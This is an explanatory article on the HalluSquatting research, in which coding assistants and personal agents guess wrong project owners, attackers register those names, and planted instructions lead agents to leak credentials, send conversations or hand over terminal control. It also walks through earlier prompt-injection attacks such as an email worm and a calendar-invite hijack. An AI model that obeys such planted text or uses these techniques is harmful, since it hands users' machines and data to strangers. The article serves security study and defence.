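# HalluSquatting: the July 2026 finding that OpenClaw, GitHub Copilot and other AI tools could be hijacked into botnets

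## What did the researchers report in July 2026?

HalluSquatting, short for "adversarial hallucination squatting", is an attack on AI tools that download software for their users. These tools often get the name of a recent, popular project wrong, and they tend to repeat the same mistake. Anyone who registers the wrong name first can place instructions there, and a tool that fetches those instructions may carry them out on the user's computer. On 8 July 2026, six researchers (Spira, Cohen, Feldman, Bitton, Wool and Nassi) published a paper demonstrating the attack on nine tools, including GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw. They argued that a criminal could use it to build a botnet, a large group of compromised computers controlled by one operator.

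The researchers include Aya Spira of Ben Nassi's group at Tel Aviv University, Stav Cohen of the Technion and Ron Bitton of the American software company Intuit, according to The Hacker News' *New HalluSquatting Attack Could Trick AI Coding Assistants Into Installing Botnet Malware* (2026). Cohen, Bitton and Nassi had earlier built a worm that spread from one AI email assistant to the next through the text of the messages, and Nassi's group had hijacked Google's Gemini assistant with a calendar invitation. Both attacks needed a way to deliver text to a particular victim, but many AI tools have no inbox or calendar that an outsider can write to. In the July paper, the researchers asked whether an attacker could still reach such tools, and reach many of them at once.

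### Agents, repositories and skills

A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions to fulfil a request. Agents can browse the web, write files and execute commands, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories*. They execute commands through the terminal, the text interface where a programmer types instructions to the computer. This ability matters here because it lets an agent do nearly anything its user could do in the terminal, including installing a program. A coding assistant is an AI agent for programmers.

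Much of what programmers ask these assistants to fetch is stored in repositories. A repository is a software project hosted on a site such as GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service that had 150 million users in May 2025. GitHub identifies each repository by its owner's name and its project name, so two people can publish projects with the same name under different accounts. Anyone can open an account under a name that nobody has taken. "Cloning" a repository means copying it to one's own machine.

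Personal assistants download add-ons called skills, which contain instructions and code that give the assistant a new ability. OpenClaw and compatible assistants install skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace that offered more than 56,000 when the researchers wrote their paper.

A hallucination is something an AI model makes up and presents as real. HalluSquatting exploits hallucinated identifiers, such as a real project's name paired with the wrong owner. If nobody owns the invented name, an attacker can register it. Older attacks use a similar method. Typosquatters register misspelled web addresses and wait for people to mistype. In "slopsquatting", attackers register invented names of software packages, which are ready-made code that programmers build into their own programs. Slopsquatting can put bad code into someone's product, whereas HalluSquatting targets the AI agent itself while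 it is working.

An attacker takes over the agent through prompt injection, which is text in material a model reads that makes the model follow the text's author instead of its user. This is possible because the user's request and the contents of a downloaded file both reach the model as text. Security researchers call the injection indirect when the hostile text is in something the agent fetches, such as a web page or a project's documentation. In the July paper, the researchers also use the word "promptware" for prompt injections built to act like malware, for instance by spreading between applications or persisting after the first contact.

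The researchers also distinguish between pushing an injection to a victim and waiting for the victim to pull it in. An attacker can push one by sending an email or calendar invitation that the victim's assistant will read. Leaving the text on a web page for an agent to fetch has until now been unlikely to succeed, because popular pages are hard to tamper with and few agents visit the pages that are easier targets. An invented name lets the attacker receive some of the requests that people meant for a popular project without touching the project itself.

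If the injection succeeds, the outsider's commands run on someone else's computer, which is called remote code execution. To build a botnet, an attacker must do this on many machines and install software on each that waits for orders. Operators use botnets to flood websites with traffic or to spread ransomware. Mirai, one of the best known, consisted largely of internet-connected cameras and routers and spread by exploiting weak and default passwords. In the researchers' scenario, the AI agent is only needed to install the bot, which then works like any other malware, without a language model.

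### The nine tools

GitHub Copilot, announced in June 2021 and developed with OpenAI, began as a tool for completing a programmer's code. It now also has an agent mode, in which Copilot decides which files to change and suggests terminal commands for the user to approve, according to GitHub's documentation. The amount of approval required depends on the product and its settings. GitHub (2026) announced the general release of a separate command-line version with options ranging from approving every action to letting Copilot run on its own. The researchers tested Copilot Chat, not the command-line version.

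OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal assistant. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released it under another name in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal, and relies on an outside language model such as Claude or GPT. A typical installation lets it run commands, read files and send data over the network.

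| Tool | What it is | What the researchers asked it to fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Code editor with a built-in assistant | A repository from GitHub |
| Cursor CLI | Cursor's assistant for the terminal | A repository from GitHub |
| Windsurf | Code editor with a built-in assistant | A repository from GitHub |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub's coding assistant, tested as Copilot Chat | A repository from GitHub |
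| Cline | Coding assistant that works inside an editor | A repository from GitHub |
| Gemini CLI | Google's assistant for the terminal | A repository from GitHub |
| OpenClaw | Personal assistant operated through messaging apps | Skills from ClawHub |
| ZeroClaw | Rewritten relative of OpenClaw with stricter security rules | Skills from ClawHub |
| NanoClaw | Small relative of OpenClaw that runs in an isolated container | Skills from ClawHub |

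### What the researchers ran, and where

The researchers asked each tool for a real project or skill by its ordinary name. They recorded whether the tool used the invented name instead, and whether planted instructions then worked. The attack's success varied considerably between tools.

Depending on the test, the planted instructions had the agent copy out credentials, send the conversation to a server, or give a remote machine control of the terminal. The credentials were fake, and the researchers owned both the server and the test computer. The Hacker News describes the payloads as harmless placeholders. "Harmless" is fair, since nobody outside the team was exposed to them, but "placeholder" slightly understates the result, because the agents did send the data and give up control of the terminal.

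The researchers registered invented names on GitHub and ClawHub and filled them with copies of the genuine software, so that anyone who arrived by accident would get what they wanted. According to the paper's ethics section, they added the hostile instructions afterwards, to copies on their own test machine. One passage about the GitHub tests reads as though the instructions were briefly in the public repository, but the ethics and limitations sections both contradict it. An ethics board approved the work in advance. The team removed the planted resources at the end of the study and reported the problem to companies before publishing.

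The researchers got AI tools to fetch the wrong resource and follow the instructions in it, on one test machine at a time. This is a step towards building a botnet, but they did not build one. They describe no trial in which they installed botnet software or linked compromised machines together, and in the abstract they write only that attackers "could" use the method to establish a botnet.

### Two headline rates

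The researchers report in the abstract that AI tools invented names in up to 85% of attempts to clone a repository and up to 100% of attempts to install a skill. Most of the coverage repeated these figures, but both need careful interpretation.

The figures are peak rates at which the tools produced wrong names. A computer is hijacked only if the attacker controls that particular name, the tool fetches what is there, and the instructions then work. The Hacker News interpreted the figures as how often assistants produced the *same* wrong name. That is a stronger claim than the abstract makes, and the difference matters because an attacker has to guess which names to claim.

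The 85% is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. In the introduction, the researchers give a figure of up to 100% for repositories too. Tom's Hardware's *New hack exploits AI hallucinations to trick agents into running malicious code* reports both "up to 85%" for recent repositories and the paper's average of 92.4% for repositories published in 2025. An average cannot be higher than the maximum, so either the 85% refers to something narrower than the abstract suggests or it is a mistake. The paper's tables, which give results by project, model and tool, are a better guide than either summary sentence.

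### From the paper to "massive botnets"

Ars Technica covered the paper on 8 July, the day it came out. Aviatrix, a security vendor, cites that article in its own summary and describes the attack as working "without direct user interaction". That is not quite right, since the user has to ask for the software first.

An entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *HalluSquatting Attack Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Spread Botnet Malware* (2026), also carries the date 8 July. It classifies the research as an incident rather than a hazard, on the ground that "the harm is realized". This is an error, because the researchers reported no victims. The OECD labels the text as AI-generated and says it does not represent the organisation's official views.

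Two days later, SecurityWeek published *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* by Eduard Kovacs, who kept closer to the paper. He described what attackers "can" do and noted that the size of the botnet would depend on how often AI tools produced the attacker's chosen name. Tom's Hardware went much further, describing a "massive army of AI agents" and suggesting that one planted project could catch tens of thousands of bots. The researchers measured nothing of the kind, and the attack they described produces ordinary bots, not AI agents.

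The phrase "massive botnets" comes from the headline of TechRadar's *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked*, published on 15 July. The article correctly lists all nine tools but describes HalluSquatting as a mixture of push and pull, although the researchers treat it as a pull attack. A day later, the Turkish newspaper Sabah covered the story in *Yapay zeka kodlama asistanlarında yeni tehlike* (2026), a short item that names the six coding tools but omits OpenClaw and related tools. Sabah describes the attack as malicious code in packages that developers add to their projects, which is closer to slopsquatting.

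Some of the exaggeration came from the researchers themselves. They write on their project website that they demonstrated remote code execution "at scale", and TechRadar quoted the sentence. They covered a wide range of tools, but they ran the hijacking tests in batches of 10 or 20 trials on their own equipment, and nobody has counted the victims that the word "massive" implies.

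## Why do AI tools invent names for real software?

People tend to remember a project's name and forget who publishes it. GitHub requires both names to locate a project, so when a user gives a coding assistant only the project's name, the language model behind the assistant has to supply the owner's. Many owners are individuals whose account names are unrelated to their projects, so the model cannot work out the owner's name from the request. It must either have learned the name in training or look it up.

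Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), who introduced HalluSquatting in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, attribute most of the errors to projects being too new for the models to have learned about them. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, based on patterns in its training text. A GitHub address must include the project's owner, and if the training text contained many links to the project, the real owner is by far the most likely name for the model to write. If the project was published after the developers collected the training text, that text contains no links to it. The model still rates some names as more likely than others, and because the address needs an owner, it usually writes one of them. A web search normally corrects the mistake, but coding assistants do not always run one.

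This process also explains why mistakes repeat. Models usually choose each fragment with some randomness, so the same request can produce different answers. If one wrong owner has most of the probability, most answers will name that owner. An attacker will find it much harder to prepare when hundreds of owners share the probability, because two answers will rarely match.

Users get little warning when a model guesses a name. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) point out in *Package Hallucinations*, an article on invented software package names, that models present made-up names as confidently as real ones. They also found that some models, particularly ChatGPT and DeepSeek, could identify their own invented packages with about 80% accuracy on a second look. A model may therefore write a made-up name at first even when it has enough information to reject it.

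### The test on 15 projects

Spira and colleagues first tested language models without a coding assistant, so that no search tool could correct a wrong answer. They chose ten projects created in 2025 that were on GitHub's trending list, and five well-known projects created between 2013 and 2018. They gave six models the short name of each project and asked for the command to download it. They repeated each request 100 times, for 9,000 queries in all, and counted an answer as wrong if it did not lead to the real project. About a tenth of the answers on recent projects contained more than one address, and for those they counted the first.

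| Model | Wrong names, ten recent projects | Wrong names, five old projects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.3% | 0% |
| Average | 92.4% | 0.9% |

Results varied very little around the averages. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a recent project with a model, the model never gave the right owner. In 25 of the 30 pairings with an old project, the model was never wrong. The worst result for an old project was 19 wrong answers out of 100, from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

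The researchers meant the old projects as a control for age, but they are also far more famous. GitHub users "star" projects they like or want to find again. The old projects had between about 184,000 and 343,000 stars each, while most of the recent ones had between 8,000 and 51,000. A model has probably read the name of a famous project's owner far more often, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of age and fame.

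Opus 4.5 gave the right owner every time for two projects created in January and February 2025, and GPT-5.2 did so 98% of the time for the first of them. Spira and colleagues write that the models only got a project right if it was created before their training data ended, which fits the paper's explanation. But age is evidently not enough. Sonnet 4.5, from the same company as Opus 4.5, was wrong every time about both projects. The researchers also ran 600 queries on a sixteenth project, which they later used in their hijacking tests. It dates from September 2024, before the other two, but Opus 4.5 named its real owner in only about 2% of answers. It seems that a project has to have existed when the developers collected the training text, and that people also have to have written about it enough for the model to learn the owner's name.

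The 92.4% figure therefore applies to requests for new projects that have suddenly become popular. The problem almost disappears for long-established projects. An attacker would choose the new ones, because many people ask for them and models have not learned who owns them. The paper gives no estimate of how many requests in ordinary use are for such projects.

### Wrong names that an outsider could claim

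An attacker can use a wrong name only if they can register it. Spira and colleagues checked the invented owners against GitHub's records and found that between 34% and 64% were real accounts with no connection to the project. These names are already taken, so the errors usually lead to a failed download, but if the account contains a project with a similar name, the user gets the wrong software without noticing. In up to 12% of responses, the models wrote a placeholder for the user to replace with the owner's name, as a manual might.

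In the remaining errors, the AI tools named plausible owners that did not exist. Of the 6,000 queries on recent projects, 1,602 (27%) produced a made-up owner name that an attacker could register. About 5,540 answers were wrong, so an attacker could exploit roughly three in ten wrong answers. The share of queries that produced a registrable name ranged from 2.8% to 58%, depending on the project.

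Even the 27% overstates what an attacker could expect from one registration. It combines all the registrable names the models produced, so an attacker would have to claim every one of them to catch the full 27%. For a recent project, a single model gave an average of 29.7 different answers in 100 attempts, compared with 1.4 for an old project.

### How far one name dominates

The researchers argue that the errors are predictable enough that an attacker would need to register only a few names. In 26 of the 60 pairs, one name accounted for more than half of the model's answers, and in 12 it accounted for at least 90%. They conclude that in those pairs a single registration would intercept most downloads.

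The paper's tables do not support that conclusion. In three of the 12 pairs, the dominant name is correct. In six others, it is wrong but appears to belong to an account that already existed. In the remaining three, all involving GPT models, an outsider could have registered a name that the model gave at least 90% of the time.

A model's error rate doesn't determine how consistent its errors are or whether the wrong names it gives are free to register. Gemini 2.5 Flash never found the right owner of a recent project, but its most common answer never made up more than 35% of its responses. In the most varied case, one model gave 91 different names in 100 attempts. Opus 4.5 was much more consistent, but most of its most common wrong answers were real accounts, so those names were already taken.

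The sixteenth project was a much easier target than the other recent ones. Four of the six models gave the same registrable name in 76% to 87% of their answers, but Sonnet 4.5 did so in 16% and Opus 4.5 in about 2%. Across all six models, this name averaged 57% of answers, while no registrable name for the ten other recent projects averaged more than about 35%. The hijacking tests on coding assistants all used this project, so their results apply to an unusually favourable case for the attacker.

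### What "transferable" means

Spira and colleagues call the attack "universal and transferable" in their title, and they write in the abstract that the invented names transfer between models. This could mean that every model makes mistakes about recent projects, which the table above confirms, or that models from different companies make similar kinds of mistake. The researchers did find the same patterns in the Gemini, GPT and Claude families. But an attacker who wants to reach users of many different tools needs different models to produce the *same* registrable name.

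It was uncommon for different models to invent the same name. The models produced 1,616 distinct names, and only 18 of these were both registrable and shared by two or more models. The news site Forkast reported that assistants often generate the same non-existent names "across models from different companies", which is wrong as a description of the typical invented name.

Counting distinct names understates the danger, however, because the shared names came up much more often than the others. Two of the 18 names came from all six models, one 209 times and the other 197 times, each about a third of the 600 answers about its project. The two GPT models gave most of these answers, about 178 of the 209 and 168 of the 197. The four models from Google and Anthropic gave each name only about 30 times in 400 answers. An attacker who claimed one of these names would have caught most requests that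 reached a GPT model and few of the rest.

The researchers also ranked the names for each project by how well they covered the six models together. For five of the ten recent projects, the top-ranked name was a wrong one that anyone could have registered. For three, it was the project's real name, and for the other two it belonged to an existing account. Every project had at least one registrable name in its top ten, but some of these ranked low. The researchers write that the top five names would intercept as many as 84% of the wrong answers for one project, but an attacker could not have registered any of those five, because the first registrable name for that project ranks tenth.

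The models' errors therefore transfer only partly from one model to another. An attacker can expect any model without a search tool to give the wrong name for a new project, and for some projects can find a wrong name that several models will give. For other projects, the most useful names are already taken, or each model tends to give a different one. Wrong skill names were more uniform, and they have a partly different cause, which is how assistants convert the name a user types into the marketplace's identifier.

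### Invented software packages

Researchers had for several years been studying slopsquatting, the older attack that uses invented package names. Bar Lanyado of the security company Lasso documented it in 2023, according to Andrew Nesbitt's *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025). The attack got its name in April 2025, when Nesbitt and Seth Larson were discussing what public package registries could learn from requests for missing packages. Nesbitt said the attack needed a good name, and Larson suggested "slopsquatting", from "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. Nesbitt posted the name on the social network Mastodon, where it caught on.

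*We Have a Package for You!*, by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (USENIX Security 2025), reports the largest early measurement. They had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript, then checked the recommended packages against lists of real ones. Commercial models invented at least 5.2% of the packages they recommended on average, and open-source models invented 21.7%. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names.

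Models also repeated their own errors. When Spracklen and colleagues gave a model the same request again, about 45% of the invented packages came back every time, and about 60% came back at least once in ten attempts. But 81% of the distinct invented names each appeared in only one model's output. In the repository test, after two more years of model development, models still repeated many of their own errors but shared few with other models.

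Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, reran Spracklen and colleagues' requests on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. Those rates are close to those of the best commercial models of 2024, so the error rate among leading commercial models had barely fallen in two years. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial ones.

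Churilov also found that, as with repositories, a few shared names accounted for a disproportionate share of the mentions of invented packages. All five models invented the same 104 names, which were less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct names but about 42% of the mentions (2,699 of roughly 6,360). Churilov suggests that models from different companies pick up the same informal names from the same tutorials and documentation, or apply a naming convention to packages that do not follow it. If so, one company cannot remove the shared errors by retraining its own model.

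Many of the shared package names were also unavailable to attackers. Churilov sent an earlier version of the list to the security team at PyPI, the main Python package registry, and to the security company Socket. PyPI's existing rules blocked more than half of the Python names and left 41 that an outsider could register. Socket judged that 12 of the 18 JavaScript names could be registered.

Small changes in method can change these rates considerably. In earlier versions of the study, Churilov counted some correct references to real packages as inventions, because a package and the code inside it can have different names. Correcting this and similar mistakes lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) contains a similar correction. Its eight models, including several small open ones, appeared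 to invent 32.3% of packages, but the rate fell to 24.7% when the researchers excluded components built into the programming language. This is still several times the rate of Churilov's models, so the improvement in open models does not extend to the small ones that people can run on their own computers.

Neither figure is directly comparable with the 92.4% for recent repositories. The package studies asked the models ordinary programming questions and calculated the rate as a share of all the packages the models mentioned, most of which were familiar. In the repository test, every query on the recent list involved a project most of the models had not learned about. The 0.9% for old repositories is probably a fairer comparison.

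The two errors also differ in how a model could avoid them. A model writing code can usually choose a package it knows well, because programmers seldom insist on a particular one. A model asked for a specific new project can't substitute another, and better knowledge of older software won't help. It has to look up the owner, ask the user or guess.

These studies do not cover the newest models, which may do better on the projects in the test. The six models in the repository test all date from 2025, and the newest model Churilov tested is from March 2026. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of techniques for improving AI-written code, lists several later releases, including GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and Gemini 4 Argon in October. Models trained on more recent text have probably seen many links to the ten projects from 2025. If Spira and colleagues are right about the cause, these models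 would still have to guess the owner of any project that became popular after their training data ended.

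## How does a wrong name let a stranger run commands?

A wrong name usually leads to a failed download at worst. It becomes dangerous if an attacker has already registered the name and the AI tool acts on what the attacker put there. In the attack that Spira and colleagues describe, the victim triggers this with a routine request.

### From a request to a command

Suppose a programmer called Dana reads about Quillbarrow, an imaginary new project that thousands of people are downloading. Its real owner's account name has nothing to do with the project. An attacker has also noticed Quillbarrow's popularity and found out which wrong account name AI tools tend to give for its owner. Nobody had that name, so the attacker registered it, published a repository called Quillbarrow there and added instructions for AI agents.

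Dana asks her coding assistant to download Quillbarrow. She spells the name correctly but leaves out the owner, whom she doesn't know. The assistant passes her request to a language model, along with a description of the tools the model can use, such as a terminal or a web search. The model writes a command to clone the repository. The command needs the owner's name, so the model guesses one without checking and gets it wrong. The assistant then runs the command. An attacker has an account under that wrong name, so the download succeeds and Dana sees no error.

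The attacker's files are now on Dana's computer, but nothing in them has run. The assistant then opens the project's documentation and sends the text to the model. If the model follows the attacker's instructions in that text, it outputs a command, which the assistant runs with the permissions Dana has given it.

The attack sometimes needs a second request from the user. In the researchers' tests, some assistants, notably Gemini CLI and Cline, read the documentation on their own after downloading a project, so a single request could be enough. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat needed a harmless follow-up, such as a question about how to run the project. A skill's instructions took effect when the user later asked the assistant to use the skill.

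Many assistants ask for approval before they run a command, as The Hacker News points out, so Dana may get a chance to stop the attack. But she thinks she has the real Quillbarrow, so a request to run its setup script would probably look reasonable to her.

Spira and colleagues tried two ways of getting an agent to act on planted text. In some trials, the planted files contained instructions for the agent to use its own tools, for instance to send a summary of the conversation to a server. In others, the files led the agent to run a script that came with the project. Some instructions were crude and openly addressed to AI agents, and a simple scan of the files could have caught them. Others read like normal documentation and didn't mention AI. Both approaches worked on several assistants.

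An assistant that follows a project's setup instructions is doing roughly what its user wants, so this attack doesn't quite fit the usual picture of a hijacked model. The instructions are harmful because they come from the wrong project. They look like ordinary documentation, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands to an AI may not flag them.

### Two separate mistakes

The attack works only if the model names the wrong owner and the assistant then trusts what it downloaded, so preventing either mistake stops it.

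If Dana's assistant looks up Quillbarrow and finds the real owner, it never contacts the attacker's account, so the planted instructions never reach it. If it downloads the wrong copy but doesn't follow the instructions, Dana has a stranger's files on her disk, but the attacker has no control over her computer. That doesn't protect her if she runs the files herself.

The attacker's odds are also lower because the tool must make both mistakes. If a tool fetched the planted copy in half of all requests and followed its instructions in half of those cases, the attack would succeed a quarter of the time.

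The model gets the name wrong mainly because of gaps in what it has learned, but it follows a stranger's instructions for a different reason. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Nassi, Schneier and Brodt, 2026) explains that nothing in a language model's design reliably separates instructions from the other text it receives.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has called it a "serious mistake" to treat prompt injection like SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In an SQL injection, someone types database commands into a form that should contain only data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent this by sending the commands and the data to the database separately, but they have no equally reliable way to separate the two for a language model. Developers add filters and train models to resist hostile instructions, but new wording can get past defences built around known attacks. Ars Technica's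 *Hackers can use 9 of the most popular AI tools to assemble* (2026) similarly describes these guardrails as limiting the damage without solving the underlying problem.

Spira and colleagues argue that the download is the decisive step. After that, they write, the coding assistants trusted the files as much as a legitimate project's, and none refused to run a payload because of its contents. Even so, the payloads failed in many trials. One of the models they tested in OpenClaw inspected the planted scripts first and sometimes declined to run them.

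### Push and pull

HalluSquatting is a pull attack, whereas the email worm and the calendar invitation from Ben Nassi's group were both push attacks.

The worm, Morris II, dates from March 2024. It targeted assistants that search a user's old messages for relevant material when drafting a new one. The attacker emails hostile instructions to the victim. When the assistant later retrieves that email, the instructions make the model copy them into the new draft, together with private information from the mailbox. Once the user sends the draft, the recipient's assistant can repeat the process. The worm becomes less effective over time because assistants tend to rank newer messages above the infected email.

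The group demonstrated the calendar attack on Google's assistant in August 2025. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), an essay that Nassi co-wrote, describes how they hid instructions in the invitation's title. To trigger the attack, the victim only had to ask about upcoming meetings. The instructions told the assistant to act later in the conversation, which can get around limits on what an assistant may do right after reading outside material. In one demonstration, the assistant opened Zoom and secretly streamed video of the user. The researchers also used the method to control smart-home devices.

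Push attacks are fairly likely to reach their target, because email and calendar programs store incoming items automatically. But they are hard to scale because, as Ars Technica notes, the attacker has to send the injection to each victim. The worm partly avoided this by getting its victims to pass it on, but it could only spread between email assistants.

A pull attack doesn't need an inbox, but the attacker has to get applications to retrieve the poisoned content. This is hard because the attacker must normally choose between a page that is easy to poison but that few agents visit and a popular one that is hard to break into. Nassi and his co-authors wrote earlier in 2026 that one piece of poisoned content can compromise anyone whose application retrieves it.

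Spira and colleagues argue that invented names solve this problem, because registering one is as easy as publishing an obscure web page. If 1,000 people ask for Quillbarrow in a week and their tools give the attacker's version of the name one time in ten, about 100 of them will download the planted files.

This makes the trade-off between reach and ease much less severe, but the attacker still can't decide which projects become popular, and a useful wrong name has to be unregistered. The opportunity may also be short, since interest in a new project can fade and later models may learn who owns it. And the attacker loses the main advantage of a push attack, the ability to choose the victim.

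According to the researchers, the earlier attacks on language models that had a good chance of reaching a victim were mostly push attacks. Pull attacks also existed, but TechRadar got the history backwards when it wrote that previous attacks had relied on them.

### Typosquatting and package squatting

Like typosquatting, HalluSquatting redirects people who are looking for something genuine. A homograph attack, which is related to typosquatting, uses a false address with characters that look almost identical to the right ones. Typosquatting and homograph attacks exploit human error, and a careful person can avoid many of them by checking the address.

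Dana typed the project's name correctly, but the language model got part of the full address wrong. She may never look at that address, since her assistant writes and runs the command. People also mistype in many different ways, whereas thousands of users may depend on the same model, which tends to repeat its mistakes.

Package squatting, or slopsquatting, is closer to HalluSquatting because it also exploits names that a model invents. Spira and colleagues emphasise that package squatting targets the program being written, whereas HalluSquatting targets the assistant. Security researchers call package squatting a supply-chain attack because the program's developer passes the malicious package on to others.

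This distinction is clear when a model only suggests code and a person decides what to install, but less clear when an AI agent installs packages itself. The Hacker News reports that in January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security found a made-up package name that AI-written instructions had spread to 237 code projects. Agents were still trying to install it every day. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could, and nobody was harmed.

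In another experiment, security researchers examined files that websites publish to help AI agents read their contents. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code inside* reports that they checked 6,214 websites and found 120 whose files referred to packages or web addresses nobody had registered. AI may have invented some of these names, but others could have been typing mistakes or abandoned projects' names. The researchers registered some of the names and published packages that would send them a signal when installed. Within an hour, they received a signal from inside a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed.

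These packages ran code on the companies' machines as soon as they were installed. An attacker using this route wouldn't need to persuade a language model to follow hidden instructions, because installing the package would be enough. HalluSquatting targets the assistant rather than a program, but the harm to the computer's owner could be much the same.

### Promptware

The word "promptware" comes from Nassi's group, which was using it by August 2024. Nassi, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Oleg Brodt of Ben-Gurion University define it as any input, such as text, an image or a sound, that is meant to exploit an application's language model and misuse the application's permissions. They chose a word that resembles "malware" because they think "prompt injection" suggests a single flaw, when many attacks now take several steps.

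They arrange these steps in a "kill chain", a term security analysts use for the stages of an attack. Defenders who fail to stop one stage may still stop the next. The table applies their seven stages to the group's two earlier attacks and to HalluSquatting, which came after their paper.

| Stage | Meaning | Email worm | Calendar invitation | HalluSquatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile text reaches the model | An email | An invitation's title | A planted repository or skill |
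| Privilege escalation | The model does something it would normally refuse to do | Role-play instructions | Delayed action | Often unnecessary |
| Reconnaissance | The model reveals what the attacker could use | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Persistence | The hostile text survives for later use | Stays in the mailbox | Stays in the calendar | An installed skill stays on the machine |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new orders | Not shown | Not shown | Remote control of the terminal, without the model |
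| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other programs or people | Copies itself into new emails | Moves from the assistant to Zoom | Not shown |
| Action on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | Data theft and spam | Secret video | Data theft and running commands |

Nassi and his co-authors applied the scheme to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The share with four or more stages rose from none of three in 2023 to seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 after that. No attack had more than five. They see the increase as evidence that attacks are becoming more like malware campaigns. But much of the list is demonstrations by security researchers, so it mainly reflects what researchers have managed to show.

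The term has drawn little published criticism. Clive Robinson, a reader commenting on the Schneier on Security essay, objected that some attacks need neither a jailbreak (a way around a model's safety training) nor remote code execution, because the attacker can find out which tools an agent has and use them as the agent normally would. Nassi and colleagues allow for this in their paper. They write that getting the text to the model is enough if it contains instructions the model would follow anyway, and they treat reconnaissance and command and control as optional. That answers the objection, but it makes the chain look more like a list of possible stages than a required sequence, since an attack can skip several and still count.

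There is also disagreement over how to classify these attacks. Simon Willison, who coined "prompt injection", separates it from jailbreaking. He uses the first term for attacks on applications that mix trusted and untrusted text, and the second for attacks that defeat a model's safety training. Nassi and his co-authors instead treat the two as successive steps in one attack. Their definition of promptware is so broad that it even covers a person who tricks a chatbot into giving forbidden information, which has little in common with a worm.

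The term applies to HalluSquatting only until the agent has installed a bot, which runs without the language model. Nassi and his co-authors had already warned that running an outsider's code can start a new kill chain unrelated to the first. Only two of their 36 cases involved an attacker who kept sending new orders through the language model itself. Attackers who could run code on the machine usually switched to ordinary malware.

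Several researchers had made AI agents run an outsider's code before the July paper. In October 2024, Johann Rehberger got a version of Claude that operates a computer to visit a web page and install malware, which then connected to his server. In August 2025, he disclosed a flaw in GitHub Copilot that also allowed remote code execution. Four months later, he presented AgentHopper, a demonstration AI virus that spread between coding assistants through repositories. HalluSquatting adds a new way to bring agents to the hostile text. The steps after that were already known, as was the difficulty of cleaning up. GitHub can delete the planted repository and the developer can correct the model, but a bot already on Dana's computer will keep running until someone removes it.

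## How often did it work on GitHub Copilot and other coding assistants?

Unlike a language model on its own, a coding assistant can look a project up before downloading it. Spira and colleagues ran 4,750 trials on Gemini CLI and Cursor CLI, without planting anything, to find out how often assistants do this. They then tried the full attack 20 times on each of six assistants. It worked in 35% of the trials on GitHub Copilot, and the success rates across the six ranged from 20% to 65%.

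### Wrong names in Gemini CLI and Cursor CLI

In the tests without planted files, the researchers asked each assistant for a project by its short name. They logged the download command it issued and any web search it made first. Both assistants ran in a mode that skips approval prompts, and every run started in an empty folder so earlier runs could not influence it.

Spira and colleagues ran Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never found the owner of a recent project when they tested the model alone. In 500 requests for the ten recent projects, the assistant searched the web only about 15% of the time. It gave a registrable name in 130 runs (26%), all without a search, and somebody else's existing project in about 21%. It gave the right project in about 11%, always after a search. In the other 43% or so, it issued no usable download command.

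The 26% is an average, and results varied widely by project. Gemini CLI gave a registrable name in 72% of runs for each of two projects and 58% for a third. These three projects accounted for 101 of the 130 registrable names. For three others, it gave none in 50 runs each.

The researchers' statement that Gemini CLI "amplifies" hallucination is confusing, because 82% of its answers that contained a usable address were wrong, compared with 100% for the model alone. They seem to mean that the assistant's answers settled more often on a kind of name that an outsider can usually register.

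Cursor CLI works with models from several companies, so the researchers could change the model while keeping the assistant the same. They gave six models the same plain instruction to download each project, 20 times per project.

| Assistant and model | Runs with a web search | Wrong names among usable answers, recent projects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 82% |
| Cursor CLI with Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 | 59–99% | 1.5–8% |
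| Cursor CLI with Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 0% |
| Cursor CLI with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | 71.5% |

Without a search tool, GPT-5.1 gave a wrong name in 99.9% of requests for recent projects. In Cursor CLI, its error rate was no more than 8% because it usually looked up who owned the project instead of guessing.

Sonnet 4.5 was wrong in every run where it didn't search and in no others, so its 71.5% mostly reflects how often it skipped the search. Opus 4.5 made no mistakes in 155 usable runs, even though it searched in only 73% of them. It could name the owners of two of the ten projects from memory, which may explain some of its correct answers without a search.

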